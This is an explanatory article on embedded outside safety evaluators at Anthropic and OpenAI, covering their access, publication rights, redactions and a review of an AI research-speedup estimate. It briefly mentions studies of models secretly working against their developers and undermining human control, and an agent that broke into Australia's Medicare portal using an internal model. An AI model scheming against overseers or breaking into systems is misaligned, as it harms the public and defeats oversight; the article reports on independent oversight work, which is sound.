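Anthropic wanted evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. An independent review of a nuclear hazard would have needed almost the same conditions. Anthropic included financial independence, which is hard to reconcile with paying Faculty, although one contract probably matters less to a firm as large as Accenture than to a small nonprofit.

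METR's team received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees could talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, but could not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withheld architecture details because evaluators might also work for other companies, but would generally try to share them, after internal approval, when it really mattered.

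Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. METR also said its report would describe the limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

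For now, these terms apply only to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. METR, in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and much more access.

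The arrangement also created a new compartment within METR. Clubic reports that the six evaluators work separately from their colleagues, and that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but if the six found a new kind of fault, they might be unable to warn colleagues testing another company's models until they had published.

### METR's November review

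METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before its staff began working inside the company, usually with some access to confidential evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February 2026 report, assessed how clearly Anthropic had explained its evidence, how sound the reasoning was and whether the claims were convincing. It did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave out the confidential evidence.

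On 5 November METR published a review of the same subject in the August report, and this time it commented on what the public had not been told. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

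Anthropic's public statement was defensible, because its estimate of 1.97 was below two and the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But few readers would have guessed how close to two the estimate was, or how unsure Anthropic was about it. An evaluator who had seen only the published report could not have pointed this out.

Brinsa, a consultant, complained that the public had received METR's verdict without most of the evidence. Readers of the Drell panel's report on nuclear warheads had the same problem, though the panel was withholding information about weapons and Anthropic was partly protecting itself from competitors.

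### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that examines their internal calculations. Each group has a defined task. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

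| Evaluator | Task | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to that of the company's risk assessors, with listed exclusions | Redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training records, monitoring data and approved employees | Redactions, and special rules for what employees say |
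| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | A few models, selected tests, records of past runs and safety documents | Redactions, and no results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which the company has not defined further | Some publication, but the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

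In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a task and training strengthens those that score well. METR will look for misbehaviour in the largest such run OpenAI has carried out, including anything the company's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would cover less than METR had proposed in October. The two have also provisionally agreed on another study of the monitoring system.

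Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its plan to investigate whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports, which can describe the questions it was unable to assess.

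OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the tool's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If the records were missing and OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that it had asked for confirmation and not received it, but it could not report what the engineer had said. The rule would prevent Apollo from publishing a mistaken rumour as fact. It would also let OpenAI decide whether Apollo could publish true information that only OpenAI's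 employees know.

Transluce has the shortest pilot, six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish the results, so the people a dangerous internal model might harm would not know about it. This is a serious gap, because the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal used an internal model without the usual safeguards. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take complaints.

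Goodfire's role is closer to that of a technical contractor, as thezvi notes. It reportedly declined to be acquired by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence. But its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, so it does not provide the same kind of public check as METR or Apollo.

### Altman's promise and OpenAI's reply

Critics quickly compared these terms with what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She valued conversations with staff because employees can point out what an evaluator has failed to look for.

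If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. These employees therefore cannot raise concerns with Apollo privately, and after the dismissals that autumn, some may decide not to raise them at all. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon without saying so.

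OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for judging safety claims.

The point about standards is only partly convincing, because evaluators already had some work to build on. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR had proposed detailed terms a month earlier, and Anthropic had shown that a company could agree to broader ones. An accepted industry standard might have helped OpenAI decide how to share training records safely, but OpenAI would have known without one that most employees can talk to their colleagues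 without permission.

In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI connected the programme with its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi thought the programme might well meet those commitments, but noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomed it because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

A narrow assignment can also be an advantage, since Apollo may learn more from four months on one difficult problem than from looking around a company with thousands of employees. But OpenAI agreed to every assignment in advance, so a danger that no single assignment covers could go unnoticed, just as Segrè missed the boxes of uranium on the other side of a wall at Oak Ridge.

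### What the evaluators stand to lose

METR, which does these assessments unpaid, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing, equipment and office space. Both depend on AI companies mainly for access, which they can't get elsewhere.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks, but admitted the comparison was imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot replace them with a group it prefers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

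METR has better protection under its terms with Anthropic than Transluce has under its terms with OpenAI, because Anthropic cannot block a report and METR can publicly object to redactions. But a company may still be less helpful the next time to an evaluator who publishes a harsh report. METR had already admitted in the *Frontier Risk Report* that the need to preserve good relations influenced its choices, and one reader commented that evaluators needed the relationship more than the companies did.

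That may have become less true after September. Both companies had made public promises, and either would now attract attention if it removed a well-known evaluator. They could more easily delay documents, approve fewer interviews or let an agreement expire, and the public might not notice unless the evaluator complained.

Giving outside evaluators access also carries risks for the companies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public computer systems. It believed that nobody had reached sensitive information. A company could reasonably cite these incidents when requiring evaluators to use its computers on its premises, but they are a weaker reason to control whom the evaluators talk to.

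Transluce and OpenAI plan a larger assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027, but have not settled the details. The six-week pilot should end around mid-January, so Transluce will probably be writing its first report while it negotiates the larger assessment with OpenAI.
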